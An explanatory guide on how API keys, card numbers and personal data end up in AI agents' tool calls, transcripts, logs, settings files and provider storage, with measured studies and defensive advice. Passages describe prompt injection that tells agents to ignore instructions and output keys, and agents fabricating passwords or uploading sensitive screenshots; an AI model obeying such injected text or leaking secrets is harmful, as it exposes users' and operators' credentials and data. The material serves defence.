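# Secrets and personal data in AI tool calls, and how to keep them out of the model's path

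## How a secret ends up in a model's output

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions, such as searching for flights, sending email or paying a bill. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives the values the operation needs. These values, called tool arguments, are part of the model's output, just like its replies to the user. If one of them is a card number, every system that stores or forwards the output also stores or forwards the card number.

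The harness is the program around the model. It sends text to the model, runs the model's tool calls, returns the results, and keeps a transcript of the session. The context is the text the model can read when it produces its next output, and it usually includes most of the transcript. In many deployments, the model runs on the servers of another company, the model provider, so the context leaves the machine that runs the harness.

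### One tool call from start to finish

Take an agent that books trips for a travel agency. A customer wants to fly from Lisbon to Toronto and, after surgery, cannot bend one knee. The booking involves four sensitive values: the agency's API key for the airline (a password for programs, which shows the airline that a request comes from the agency), the traveller's card number, the passport number, and the medical need that decides the seat. In a careless design the model writes all four:

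```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "book_flight",
  "input": {
    "api_key": "EXAMPLE-KEY-7Q2M9",
    "from": "LIS",
    "to": "YYZ",
    "date": "2027-02-11",
    "card_number": "4111 1111 1111 1111",
    "passport_number": "P0000000",
    "seat_request": "Aisle, extra legroom: cannot bend left knee"
  }
}
```

The layout follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers, but the values are made up. The "name" field identifies the tool, "input" holds the arguments, and "id" lets the harness match the result to the request.

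The cycle begins when the harness sends the model the customer's message and a list of available tools. Each tool has a schema that lists its arguments and their types. If a developer makes "api_key" a required argument, the model must write the key to call the tool. The model writes the call one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes a card number the same way it writes an airport's name, because there is no separate channel for sensitive values.

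When a tool call is streamed, the application receives its arguments in fragments. In a sample from Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, "San Francisco, CA" arrives in pieces that include "San", "Francisc" and "o,". By default, the service waits until the model has finished a value and then sends it in pieces. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes a faster mode that sends the pieces as the model generates them. A filter that inspects each fragment separately could miss a card number split across several.

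At this point nothing has happened at the airline. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The harness takes the arguments out of the call, runs the booking code and puts the outcome, say a confirmation number, into a result block. It then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same round trip. The provider's servers, which just produced the card number as output, therefore receive it back as input. If the agent then reserves a hotel and emails the itinerary, each further request normally includes the number too, though it isn't needed for either task.

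Failed tool calls can create more copies of a secret. Anthropic says its Claude models retry two or three times with corrections when a call is invalid or lacks an argument. Each retry may write the sensitive values out again. An error message can also repeat the value that caused the error.

Some tools run on the provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, usually runs web search and code execution itself and passes the output to the model before the application receives a response. A filter in the customer's harness therefore cannot remove secrets from that output before it reaches the model.

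### Why protection downstream comes too late

Suppose the agency and the airline both take ordinary security precautions. The harness encrypts its connections to the model provider and the airline. The airline keeps passport numbers in a database that only certain employees can open. The agency stores its API key in a vault, a program that holds secrets in encrypted form and releases them only to authorised software. These downstream protections guard a value on its way to the system that uses it, or once it is there.

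Encryption in transit protects a tool call from someone listening on the network, but the machines at either end decrypt it to plain text. An airline's access rules govern its database, but they don't apply to a transcript that contains the same passport number. A vault protects a key only until it releases the key. If the harness fetches the key and puts it in the context so that the model can copy it into "api_key", the key ends up in the transcript even though the vault worked as intended.

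The model writes the card number into the tool call's arguments before the call reaches the airline, so the number is in the model's output even if the airline rejects the booking.

### Three ways in

Users often type secrets or personal data into the chat themselves, as when an agent asks how a customer would like to pay and the customer replies with payment details. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), an analysis of sessions with a security agent, found that users pasted API keys, private keys and the contents of configuration files into their prompts. Some pasted whole captured web requests, including login tokens. In 1,758 sessions (0.76% of the corpus), users pasted internal hostnames and similar details of live systems, typically to give the agent background. These users may not be representative, though one would have expected users of a security tool to know the risk.

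A secret can also arrive in a tool result or a file, without anyone typing it into the conversation. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent session in which a debugging command listed the programs running on a machine. The listing showed the full command that had started an experiment, which included a cloud API key. The harness appended the listing to the transcript, as it does with any tool output, and the key stayed in the context for later turns. A scanner that looks for the usual "api_key=" pattern can easily miss a key in that position.

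Printed output is a large source of accidental leaks. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents, and found credential leaks in 520 of them. In 437 of those, the cause was negligence, not malice. These 437 skills had 1,371 issues, 73.5% of which came from debugging statements and other output that exposed sensitive values. Printing a login token does little harm on a programmer's own screen, but an agent's harness captures whatever a script prints and puts it into the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed both the token that gives access to the account and the token that renews that access.

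Secrets can also reach the model through configuration files. An agent that opens one to fix a broken connection reads any keys stored in it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens. The paper also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid.

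The third way a secret gets into a model's output is that the model makes it up. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the security company Irregular, reports that asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations produced only 30 different passwords, one of which came up 18 times. Coding agents also made up passwords for database configurations when developers hadn't mentioned passwords, and the browser agent ChatGPT Atlas made one up while registering an account on a website. An AI travel agent could do the same when opening a hotel account for a customer. A password created this way is weak, and its first copy is in a transcript.

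Models also invent identifiers. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports on a factory analytics agent whose tools accepted any text as an argument. Over 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, a small model by late-2026 standards, so stronger models may well do better. A made-up passport number usually spoils the booking without exposing anyone, but a made-up email address may lead the harness to send a real itinerary to a stranger.

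### Secrets and personal data

The four values in the booking differ in what anyone can do about a leak. A secret here means a value that grants access and that its owner can replace. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, and most of it stays true after a leak.

| Value | Purpose in the booking | Repair after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Airline API key | Shows that the request comes from the agency | The agency revokes it and obtains another |
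| Card number | Payment | The bank issues a new card; the customer disputes any fraud |
| Passport number | Identifies the traveller | A new passport usually has a new number, but takes time and money; name and birth date stay the same |
| Medical need | Decides the seat | None |

The card number is personal data, but like a secret, it can be replaced after a leak. Replacement has limits even for the API key, because revoking it does not undo what someone already did with it.

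Xia and Park similarly distinguish credentials from details that identify a person, an organisation or a computer system, and point out that tools built for one kind tend to miss the other. For example, a credential scanner would not flag a file called "layoff_bob.pdf" in a folder called "legal".

### Who might read a copy

Other software on the same computer may be able to read a secret. Chen and colleagues found skills that passed credentials as command-line arguments, which other programs on the machine can read. Another skill wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that every program can open on most Unix systems. Beyond the computer, a secret can reach the vendors that host an agency's logs, then the model provider and the provider's own suppliers, such as cloud hosts. Xia and Park note that a provider may retain, log or cache what it receives. Some consumer services also train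 on users' content unless the user opts out.

Later users are a less obvious audience for secrets. In 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some people the titles of other people's conversations. More often, the agent itself shows them the information. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested for this in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). In a task very close to the running example, with no attacker involved, they gave agents a passport number, a date of birth and a card number, and had them book a flight and enter it in a calendar that other people could see. This was one of six Korean-designed scenarios. Across the six, only 18.3% to 36.4% of completed runs met every criterion for correctness and safe handling, depending on the model and on which institute ran the test. The criteria allowed the agent to pay with the card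 number, so even a run that met them all could leave that number in the transcript.

A model's output is sometimes public. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook, found 572 strings that matched the pattern of an API key in public posts and comments by 101 agents, though a match doesn't prove that the key works.

Attackers can break into any of these stores, or they can get the model to reveal the secrets. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Chen and colleagues tested skills with pages that told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and output the API key. They found 237 skills that rarely or never leaked in ordinary runs but leaked when they processed such text.

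### From exposure to harm

A copy of a secret in a log does no damage by itself. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from exposure to harm into five stages, illustrated below with the airline key.

1. Introduction. A reusable secret enters a message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration. Here, the agency's developer writes the key into the standing instructions that the harness sends with every session.
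2. Propagation. The key spreads to the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages.
3. Trigger. An injected instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse. A hotel page with hidden text might do it.
4. Execution. Someone uses the key, and can do whatever the key permits. If it covers all the agency's bookings, that includes cancelling other customers' flights.
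5. Persistence. The key goes on working outside the original session, for anyone who holds it, until the agency revokes it or it expires.

Kenney and colleagues argue that good design can eliminate the first two stages, because most of these places have nothing to copy if the key never enters the model's text or the agent's runtime. Hiding the key does not address the last two stages, because an injected instruction can still cause an agent to cancel flights over a connection it has permission to use, even if the agent never sees the key. Although the researchers work for Corvic AI, whose vault they tested, they rate the vault as barely reducing the threat from a connection with too much authority.

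The chain fits secrets better than it fits the rest of the booking. A medical detail, such as the one about the traveller's knee, can hurt the traveller as soon as an employer or insurer reads it. Limiting what a key may do doesn't help, because no one has to log in with the detail to cause harm, and no one can revoke it afterwards. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come in the first two stages. The airline needs to know about the seat, but the model doesn't necessarily have to write down the reason.

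## Tracing the copies in transcripts, logs and local files

To keep a passport number out of the model's path, the travel agency first has to find out where the number goes now. Some copies are with the model provider, whose disks the agency can't inspect. The others are on systems the agency runs or pays for and can search itself: the harness, staff computers, code repositories, the log store and the monitoring service.

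### Searching with fake values

The most dependable way to find the copies is to run the agent with fake values and then look for them. Chen and colleagues did this with agent skills. They gave each skill mock credentials with a unique marker, and recorded network traffic, system calls, file changes and printed output while it ran. An operator can do the same on a smaller scale:

1. Invent a value for each sensitive argument, in a format the tool will accept, and use a new set for every run. Any hit then identifies both the argument and the run.
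2. Put each value where the real one would start out. The API key goes into the vault or configuration file, and the card number into the customer's message.
3. Using the airline's test system, run one booking that succeeds, one that the airline rejects, and one that somebody kills halfway. Errors and crashes write to files that a successful run never touches.
4. Answer permission prompts as a hurried employee would, which includes choosing "don't ask again".
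5. Search the project folder and its version history, the home and temporary folders, the shell history, the log store, the monitoring service and the backups. Look for encoded forms such as Base64, and for fragments, because some logs cut long lines.
6. For each hit, write down who can read it and what will eventually delete it. If nobody can name anything that will, treat the copy as permanent.
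7. Repeat the exercise when the harness changes, since an update can add a log or alter a default.

A text search works well for keys and card numbers, but it can miss mentions of the traveller's knee, which the model may word differently each time. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, compared detection methods on a test set of 1,000 pieces of agent activity. A search for exact markers found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for known formats, such as card numbers and diagnosis codes, raised that to 18%. A language model that read for meaning found about 93%. A person or a model therefore has to read the transcripts to find medical and similar details. Screenshots also need a separate check, because a text search does not detect words in an image.

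The table lists the copies to expect. The lifetimes are typical, and the agency's own settings may change them.

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The model, the harness and the provider's servers | Until the session ends or the harness trims it; resuming the session brings it back |
| Visible reasoning | Anyone with the transcript | As long as the transcript |
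| Tool argument | Anyone with the transcript; the tool's own code | As long as the transcript, plus any log the tool keeps |
| Echo in a result or error | Anyone with the transcript; staff who read error logs | As long as the longer-lived of the two |
| Session file | The user, and any program running under the user's account | Until the harness or the user deletes it; longer in backups |
| Saved command approval | Anyone with the project folder; everyone, if the folder is public | Until someone edits the file; indefinitely in version history |
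| Crash or request dump | The user, and support staff who receive it | Often until someone notices it |
| Screenshot | Anyone with the folder, ticket or repository that holds it | Until someone deletes it there |
| Monitoring trace | Developers, operations staff and the monitoring vendor | The monitoring service's retention period |
| Shared transcript | Anyone with the link or file | Until the owner withdraws it; recipients may keep copies |

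### How often the harness resends a value

Many harnesses send the whole transcript with every request. If the model writes a card number in call 3 of a 40-call session, the harness resends that number in the input of calls 4 to 40, which is 37 times. In general, in a session of N calls, the harness resends a value from call k a further N − k times.

If the airline's reply repeats the card number, that reply also goes to the model in calls 4 to 40, bringing the total to 74 transmissions. Failed calls can raise the total further. Suppose the model tries the booking in calls 3, 4 and 5, writing the number each time, and the first two attempts produce error messages that quote it. The three attempts account for 37 + 36 + 35 = 108 transmissions and the two errors for 37 + 36 = 73, for a total of 181.

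A value that is present from the start is sent with all 40 calls. This usually happens to a key in an agent's instruction file, a document such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that a coding agent reads when a session begins. Such a key enters every session in the project, including the many that never use it. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in these files. The security company repeatedly saw troubleshooting notes on an "API key invalid" error that marked the harmless placeholder as the mistake.

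These figures count transmissions. The number of stored copies depends on what the operator logs. An append-only session file holds the card number once for each message that contains it. A monitoring service that saves each request in full holds 37 copies in the simplest case, plus one in the saved response to call 3. Deleting the line from the session file leaves those 38 copies in place.

Some harnesses shorten a long session by dropping old messages or replacing them with a summary. This ends the series early, as long as any summary leaves the number out.

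The count also changes if the provider stores the conversation on its own servers. With OpenAI's Responses API, for example, a harness can send only the new message and the identifier of the previous response. The harness then never resends the model's tool call, so the count falls from 37 to zero. If the airline's reply repeats the card number, the harness sends that copy once, in call 4. The operator's request logs therefore contain far fewer copies. However, the model still reads the card number in calls 4 to 40, because the provider puts the earlier conversation back into the context each time, and an instruction injected in call 30 could still extract it. The provider now holds the lasting copy, under its own retention terms.

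### Printed output and the skills study

Many echoes are printed output that the harness passes back to the model. Chen and colleagues give the best measurement of the problem, at least for skills. They took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, on February 12, 2026, and drew a stratified random sample of one in ten of its 170,226 skills.

The researchers used a keyword search and code analysis to narrow the 17,022 sampled skills to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an isolated container that held the mock credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing a hostile instruction. A skill counted as suspicious if it exposed a credential in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run. Three reviewers then manually compared the behavior of the 1,427 suspicious skills with their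 documentation. Most had sent a credential where their documentation said they would. The other 520 were the leaking skills already described.

Of the 437 skills that leaked secrets through negligence, 352 (80.5%) exposed them in debugging statements or other output. Including malicious skills, 394 of the 520 leaked secrets through printed output. One leftover print statement in the travel agency's booking script could therefore put the airline key in the transcript, even if the model never wrote the key.

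Other routes were rarer. In 77 skills, credentials went into command-line arguments or web addresses, both of which other software tends to log. Only five skills left them in shell histories, temporary files or caches. That count is probably a poor guide to real computers, where such files build up over months of use, because each test started in a fresh container and had a two-minute limit.

The overall rate of 3.1% may also be too low. The keyword search removed 8,343 skills before anyone ran them, including any that handled a secret under an unusual name. The study also reports that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. That figure looks too high, because 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs.

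### Messages between agents

The agency might split its work between several agents, with a coordinator that talks to the customer and assistants that book flights and hotels. Each hand-off is a new message, and in many harnesses the coordinator sends it by writing a tool call. The card number may then appear in the coordinator's transcript, in the hand-off and in the assistant's transcript, which is itself resent repeatedly.

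AgentLeak tests systems of this type. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios for it, set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In the median scenario, the agents had access to 29 sensitive fields and needed three. For example, an appointment scheduler needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. A field counted as leaked if it appeared in a channel and the task didn't require it. Half the scenarios involved no attacker.

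The benchmark can record seven channels, including tool arguments, tool results, logs and generated files. Its large-scale results cover only three of them, so it gives no leak rate for tool arguments. The nearest substitute is the rate for messages between agents:

| Channel | Runs with at least one leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
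| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three channels, several agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work moved unneeded details out of the final answers and into messages that the customer never sees. An auditor who read only the final answers would have passed 41.7% of all runs despite a leak elsewhere, or about three in five of the runs that leaked.

The percentages are based on a strict standard, which counts a diagnosis as leaked when one agent passes it to another inside the same hospital, even if no outsider reads it. That is too strict for measuring harm, but it suits an inventory, which is meant to find every place that holds the value. An expert who checked 100 of the detected leaks agreed with 94. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the tests ran between October 2025 and January 2026, and current models may pass on less. The agency would have to test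 its own system to find out.

The model's reasoning is another internal channel. Some harnesses show or save the reasoning a model produces before it answers, and the model may repeat a passport number there while matching it to a field. Green and colleagues, cited by El Yagoubi and colleagues, found that reasoning models often put sensitive user data in their reasoning even when the final answer contained none. Encrypting the reasoning does not fully protect it, because in August 2026 researchers showed they could read encrypted reasoning blocks held in client logs.

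### Files on the user's computer

A harness normally saves each session to disk so that the user can resume it. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, points out that Claude Code's session file collects secrets that users paste, that the agent reads, and that the agent prints in a reply or writes into a new file. Writing a secret into a new file also leaves a copy in a separate file-history folder. The blog describes the session file as unencrypted text that keeps growing. Claude Code has a setting that deletes old sessions, contrary to the blog's claim that the file is never purged, but the default of 30 days still leaves a working airline key in a text file for a long time.

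According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps the user's login session and the settings for many MCP servers in `.claude.json` in the home folder, and retains the five most recent backups of its configuration files. If a developer put an API key in the server settings and later removed it, the key could remain in a backup until newer backups replace it.

Anyone who can run a program under the user's account can usually read all of this. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) shows what such a program can find. Its data from 6,943 computers compromised in Shai-Hulud 2.0, an attack that spread through software packages, contained 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets, or almost nine per secret. Some copies of the same secret may have been on different machines, and agents did not create them all. Still, an operator who finds one copy of a key on a developer's laptop should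 expect more.

### Saved approvals in Claude Code

A coding agent often asks for permission before it runs a command. In Claude Code, one of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". The first time a user gives such a standing approval, Anthropic's documentation explains, Claude Code creates a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Some of the saved rules are general patterns that cover a family of commands. Others are the exact command, character for character. Suppose a developer at the agency lets the agent look up a booking with this command:

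```bash
PGPASSWORD=example-only psql -h db.example.com bookings
```

If Claude Code saves the exact command, it also saves the database password in a settings file, where few people would think to look.

Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 report by the software security company Apiiro, which found 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Of these, 1,122, or about 1.1%, held at least one secret. The secrets included 379 database passwords, which were the largest group, along with 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been there for at least 217 days.

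The 1.1% average combines light and heavy users, whose risks differ greatly. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), a German account of the research, reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, against fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Approvals accumulate, so a developer who has used the agent on one project for a year is at much greater risk than average. Apiiro also compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code wrote the full approved command to a file in the project by default. The behaviour was the same with recent models because the harness, not the model, saves the approvals.

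Press reports give different totals for the secrets. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets "and another 1,160", which would total 2,282. According to the breakdown in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), 1,122 is the number of files, and those files held 1,379 different secrets. Adding the other 1,160 gives 2,539.

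| Where the secrets were | Number of secrets |
|---|---|
| Current public copies of the local settings file (1,122 files) | 1,379 |
| Only in older versions of that file | 734 |
| Shared settings files, saved agent transcripts and similar (by subtraction) | 426 |
| Total, in 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

The last two groups add up to InfoQ's 1,160. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It says that two common secret scanners both missed 215 secrets, but the 215 were files.

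Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, so some of the 2,539 may have expired. According to IT Post, the company counted a value as a real secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared next to the address of a public server. After a warning from Apiiro, one organisation confirmed that its key still worked. Apiiro sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but the files are public, so anyone can check for them.

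Accounts differ on how the files became public. Claude Code tries to keep them private by adding the file to a list that Git, the version-control program, ignores. That list applies only to one user on one computer and isn't copied with the project, so it gives no protection when a colleague copies the project to another machine. It also has no effect on a file that Git already tracks, and each new approval is then added to that file without warning the user. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the tool ignores the file automatically and that people must have created and checked in these copies by hand. Apiiro's data only partly fit that explanation. Of the 1,105 repositories that the company traced, 539 had a commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the file and listed Claude as a co-author. These co-author lines show that the agent often took part, though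 not who decided to include the file.

Cherny also recommended auto mode, in which Claude Code judges routine commands itself and asks the user less often. When another commenter pointed out that auto mode can still save a sensitive command if it does ask, Cherny called this a "good catch" and said the team was working on it. He named basic secret scanning as one option but gave no date.

The problem was known before November. A user had reported it to Anthropic in August 2025, and an automated process closed the report for inactivity the following January. In February 2026, ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* warned that secrets were collecting in the folders of several coding assistants, and that those folders were ending up on GitHub.

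The settings file can leak through published packages as well as through GitHub. Packages are bundles of code that others install, and a developer who publishes one may include the file with the rest of the folder. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a search for the file on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The security company scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of those files, 33, spread over 30 packages, contained live credentials. That is about one file in 13, a far higher share than on GitHub, though the two companies used different samples and different tests for what counts as a secret.

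The agency's developers can avoid creating most of these copies. If a command refers to the password by the name of an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to programs), the saved approval contains only the name. Approving a general command pattern also keeps the arguments out of the file, but lets the agent run more commands without asking. Existing files need checking even if they have never left the laptop.

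### Dumps and screenshots

When a request to the model fails, a harness may save the whole request so a developer can see what went wrong. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, writes these request dumps. Because a request usually includes the transcript so far, a dump from call 30 can contain the card number from call 3, the customer's messages and every tool result in between. A common precaution is to remove the login key from the dump's headers, but this leaves the transcript data in the file. That data is also likely to spread, since people attach dumps to bug reports.

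When a program fails, the operating system may save the contents of its memory in a crash dump, which can include even a key that the harness fetched from the vault and never showed to the model. The test procedure therefore includes a run that somebody kills halfway. The method of killing matters, because an ordinary request to stop may not produce a dump.

Agents that work with websites often take screenshots to find the next button or check that a change looks right. An agent on the airline's payment page may capture the card number and the traveller's name in one image. In the leak known as PixelLeak, coding agents posted such screenshots in public GitHub repositories. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and that the images included billing records. A filter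 that removes card numbers from text would have missed them. For the inventory, the agency should list every folder, ticket system and repository where its agents can upload images, and open a sample of what is there.

### What monitoring tools record by default

A trace is a detailed log of an agent's steps, and most companies that run agents keep traces to find faults and control costs. Whether a trace contains tool arguments depends on the tool and its settings.

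OpenTelemetry, the most widely used open standard for traces, has conventions for AI systems that define fields for a tool's name, arguments and result. Software that follows these conventions omits the arguments, the result and the full text of prompts and replies unless the operator opts in. With the default settings, a trace of the travel booking would show that the agent called `book_flight`, how long the call took and whether it failed.

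Other tools record the contents by default. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes the inputs and outputs of tool calls in its traces and sends the traces to OpenAI. Developers can turn off tracing or exclude only the sensitive contents. LangSmith, a commercial tracing service, also stores inputs and outputs unless the developer chooses to hide them. With either tool, an agency that kept the default settings would have card numbers and medical details in its traces.

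Even the cautious defaults can let sensitive data into traces. Tracing libraries commonly record the error message when a program crashes, so if the airline's software answers "invalid passport number P0000000", the number can reach the trace even with argument logging off. General web tracing records the address of each request, including the tool's key if the tool puts it there. Developers also turn on full logging to investigate a fault and then forget to turn it off. The agency therefore learns more from searching its traces for the fake values than from reading the settings page, and it should include a failed booking in the search.

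More people can usually read traces than can read the booking database. A support engineer who isn't allowed to open passport records may well have access to the monitoring service, and so may the company that runs it. People also export traces, for example to spreadsheets for quality checks or to test sets for new models, and the service's retention period doesn't apply to those exports. Removing sensitive values before the trace is written limits what all of these copies expose.

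People also spread transcripts by sharing them. An employee might send a colleague a link to a session that went well, or paste a long excerpt into a public bug report. Someone who shares a session to show the final itinerary also shares the tool calls behind it, unless the sharing tool removes them. Some tools save transcripts in the project folder, where developers can commit them to a repository along with the code, and Apiiro found secrets in transcripts committed this way. KIberblick advises teams to treat agent folders such as `.claude`, `.cursor` and `.specstory`, and the notes that agents leave for later sessions, like files meant to hold passwords.

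## Judging what the model provider and its suppliers keep

The travel agency has to rely on the model provider's written promises about the copies it holds, and on outside evidence of how well companies keep such promises. Two disclosures in November 2026 added substantially to that evidence. A security company published a large test with fake secrets, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, explained how attackers had used stored agent transcripts to get into its internal systems.

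### What can remain after the model has answered

Most providers keep prompts and outputs in abuse-monitoring logs for a few weeks so that automated checks, and sometimes employees, can look for misuse. They do this even if the customer never asked them to store anything.

Stored conversations are a product feature that, in a chat app, lets the user return to past chats. When OpenAI's Responses API stores conversations for a harness, it keeps them for 30 days by default.

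Providers also cache prompts. When many requests begin with the same text, the provider saves the results of processing that text and reuses them. Anthropic keeps this cache for five minutes or an hour, as the customer chooses, and OpenAI offers up to 24 hours on some models. The cache holds numbers computed from everything in that text, including any secrets or personal data.

A court can override the normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The duty to keep new data ended that September. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and outputs after answering.

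Material that a user has allowed to be used for training goes into separate datasets, and deleting the original chat may not remove the material from those datasets. A model trained on it may also memorize parts of it.

Resending data restarts all of these periods. If the agency's harness sends the passport number again in call 40, the provider logs it again, and the 30 days run from that call. An employee who resumes the same session every week can keep the number in a "30-day" log for as long as the session continues.

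### Written terms at three large providers

The table gives the main retention periods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by the end of 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so a buyer should read the current version and save a dated copy.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; used for training unless the user opts out | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
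| Ordinary paid API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; no training unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days; no training unless the customer agrees | 55 days in the Gemini API's abuse logs; no training |
| Zero retention | Needs OpenAI's approval | Needs an agreement with Anthropic | On Google Cloud, needs an exemption from abuse logging and caching switched off |
| Exceptions to zero retention | Images flagged as child sexual abuse material; legal duties | Legal duties; content flagged as misuse, for up to two years | Some features, such as grounding answers in Google Search, which stores data for 30 days |

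The type of account matters more than the company. An employee who pastes a customer's passport number into a personal chat account does so under consumer terms, even if their employer has a strict contract with the same provider. Google's API carries a similar risk on its free tier, where Google may use prompts to improve its products and let human reviewers read them. Google tells free-tier users not to submit sensitive information.

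Zero retention also covers only some of a provider's features. Anthropic's batch service, which processes large jobs at a discount, isn't covered and keeps results for 29 days. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them. If the provider's servers call an outside tool for the agent, whoever runs the tool may keep the arguments under its own terms. The agency therefore has to check the features its harness uses against the provider's list of those eligible for zero retention.

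### How Dragos traced leaks with fake secrets

A provider's written terms describe what it intends to do with prompts. To find out what happens in practice, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt carried its own canaries, fake secrets that show where they leaked if someone uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and zero-retention settings were ignored.

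The canaries included web links, passwords, hostnames and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the AWS keys were real but opened only empty accounts, with full logging. The method works like this:

1. The researchers create a key and put it in a single prompt.
2. They record the model, the router (a service that passes requests on to other companies), the privacy setting and the time.
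3. Somebody tries the key, and Amazon logs the attempt along with the address it came from.
4. The researchers look up the key and find the one request that contained it.

A single hit identifies only the route the key took, which may run through several companies. If the prompt went through a router to a host, either could have leaked the key, and so could an undisclosed company in between. Comparing routes helps narrow down the source. If keys leak whenever they go to a certain host, whichever router carries them, and keys sent through the same routers to other hosts don't leak, the host is the likely source.

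Dragos also mapped the routes its requests took. The requests contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. The researchers also sent slightly malformed requests, because each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, which exposes the chain. They traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they couldn't identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

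A hit is strong evidence of a leak, since the secret existed nowhere else. Getting no hits is much weaker evidence of safety, because a thief may copy a key and never try it. The method also works better for secrets than for personal data, because someone who read about the traveller's knee in a stolen prompt would not set off an alarm.

### The three breaches

Attackers had broken into three providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The providers handled real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

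The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent in one request to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request that Dragos sent in those periods. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some of the keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

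The attacker tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and attempted to create new users to keep access. This produced tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. Keys sent to two providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably compromised both. On November 1 the attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven security testing tool, to check which keys still worked.

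In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag. The published accounts don't establish how these requests were stolen. The providers may have stored prompts they had promised not to store, or the attackers may have copied the prompts while the servers were processing them. The second could happen even if the providers kept their promise, because zero retention covers only what a provider keeps after answering. KBY Technologies makes the same point about the October breach, saying that no retention setting could have stopped the theft if it happened as requests arrived.

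Dragos has not named the three providers. Some companies have since disclosed their own incidents, which supports the general finding, though nobody has publicly matched those incidents to Dragos's three cases.

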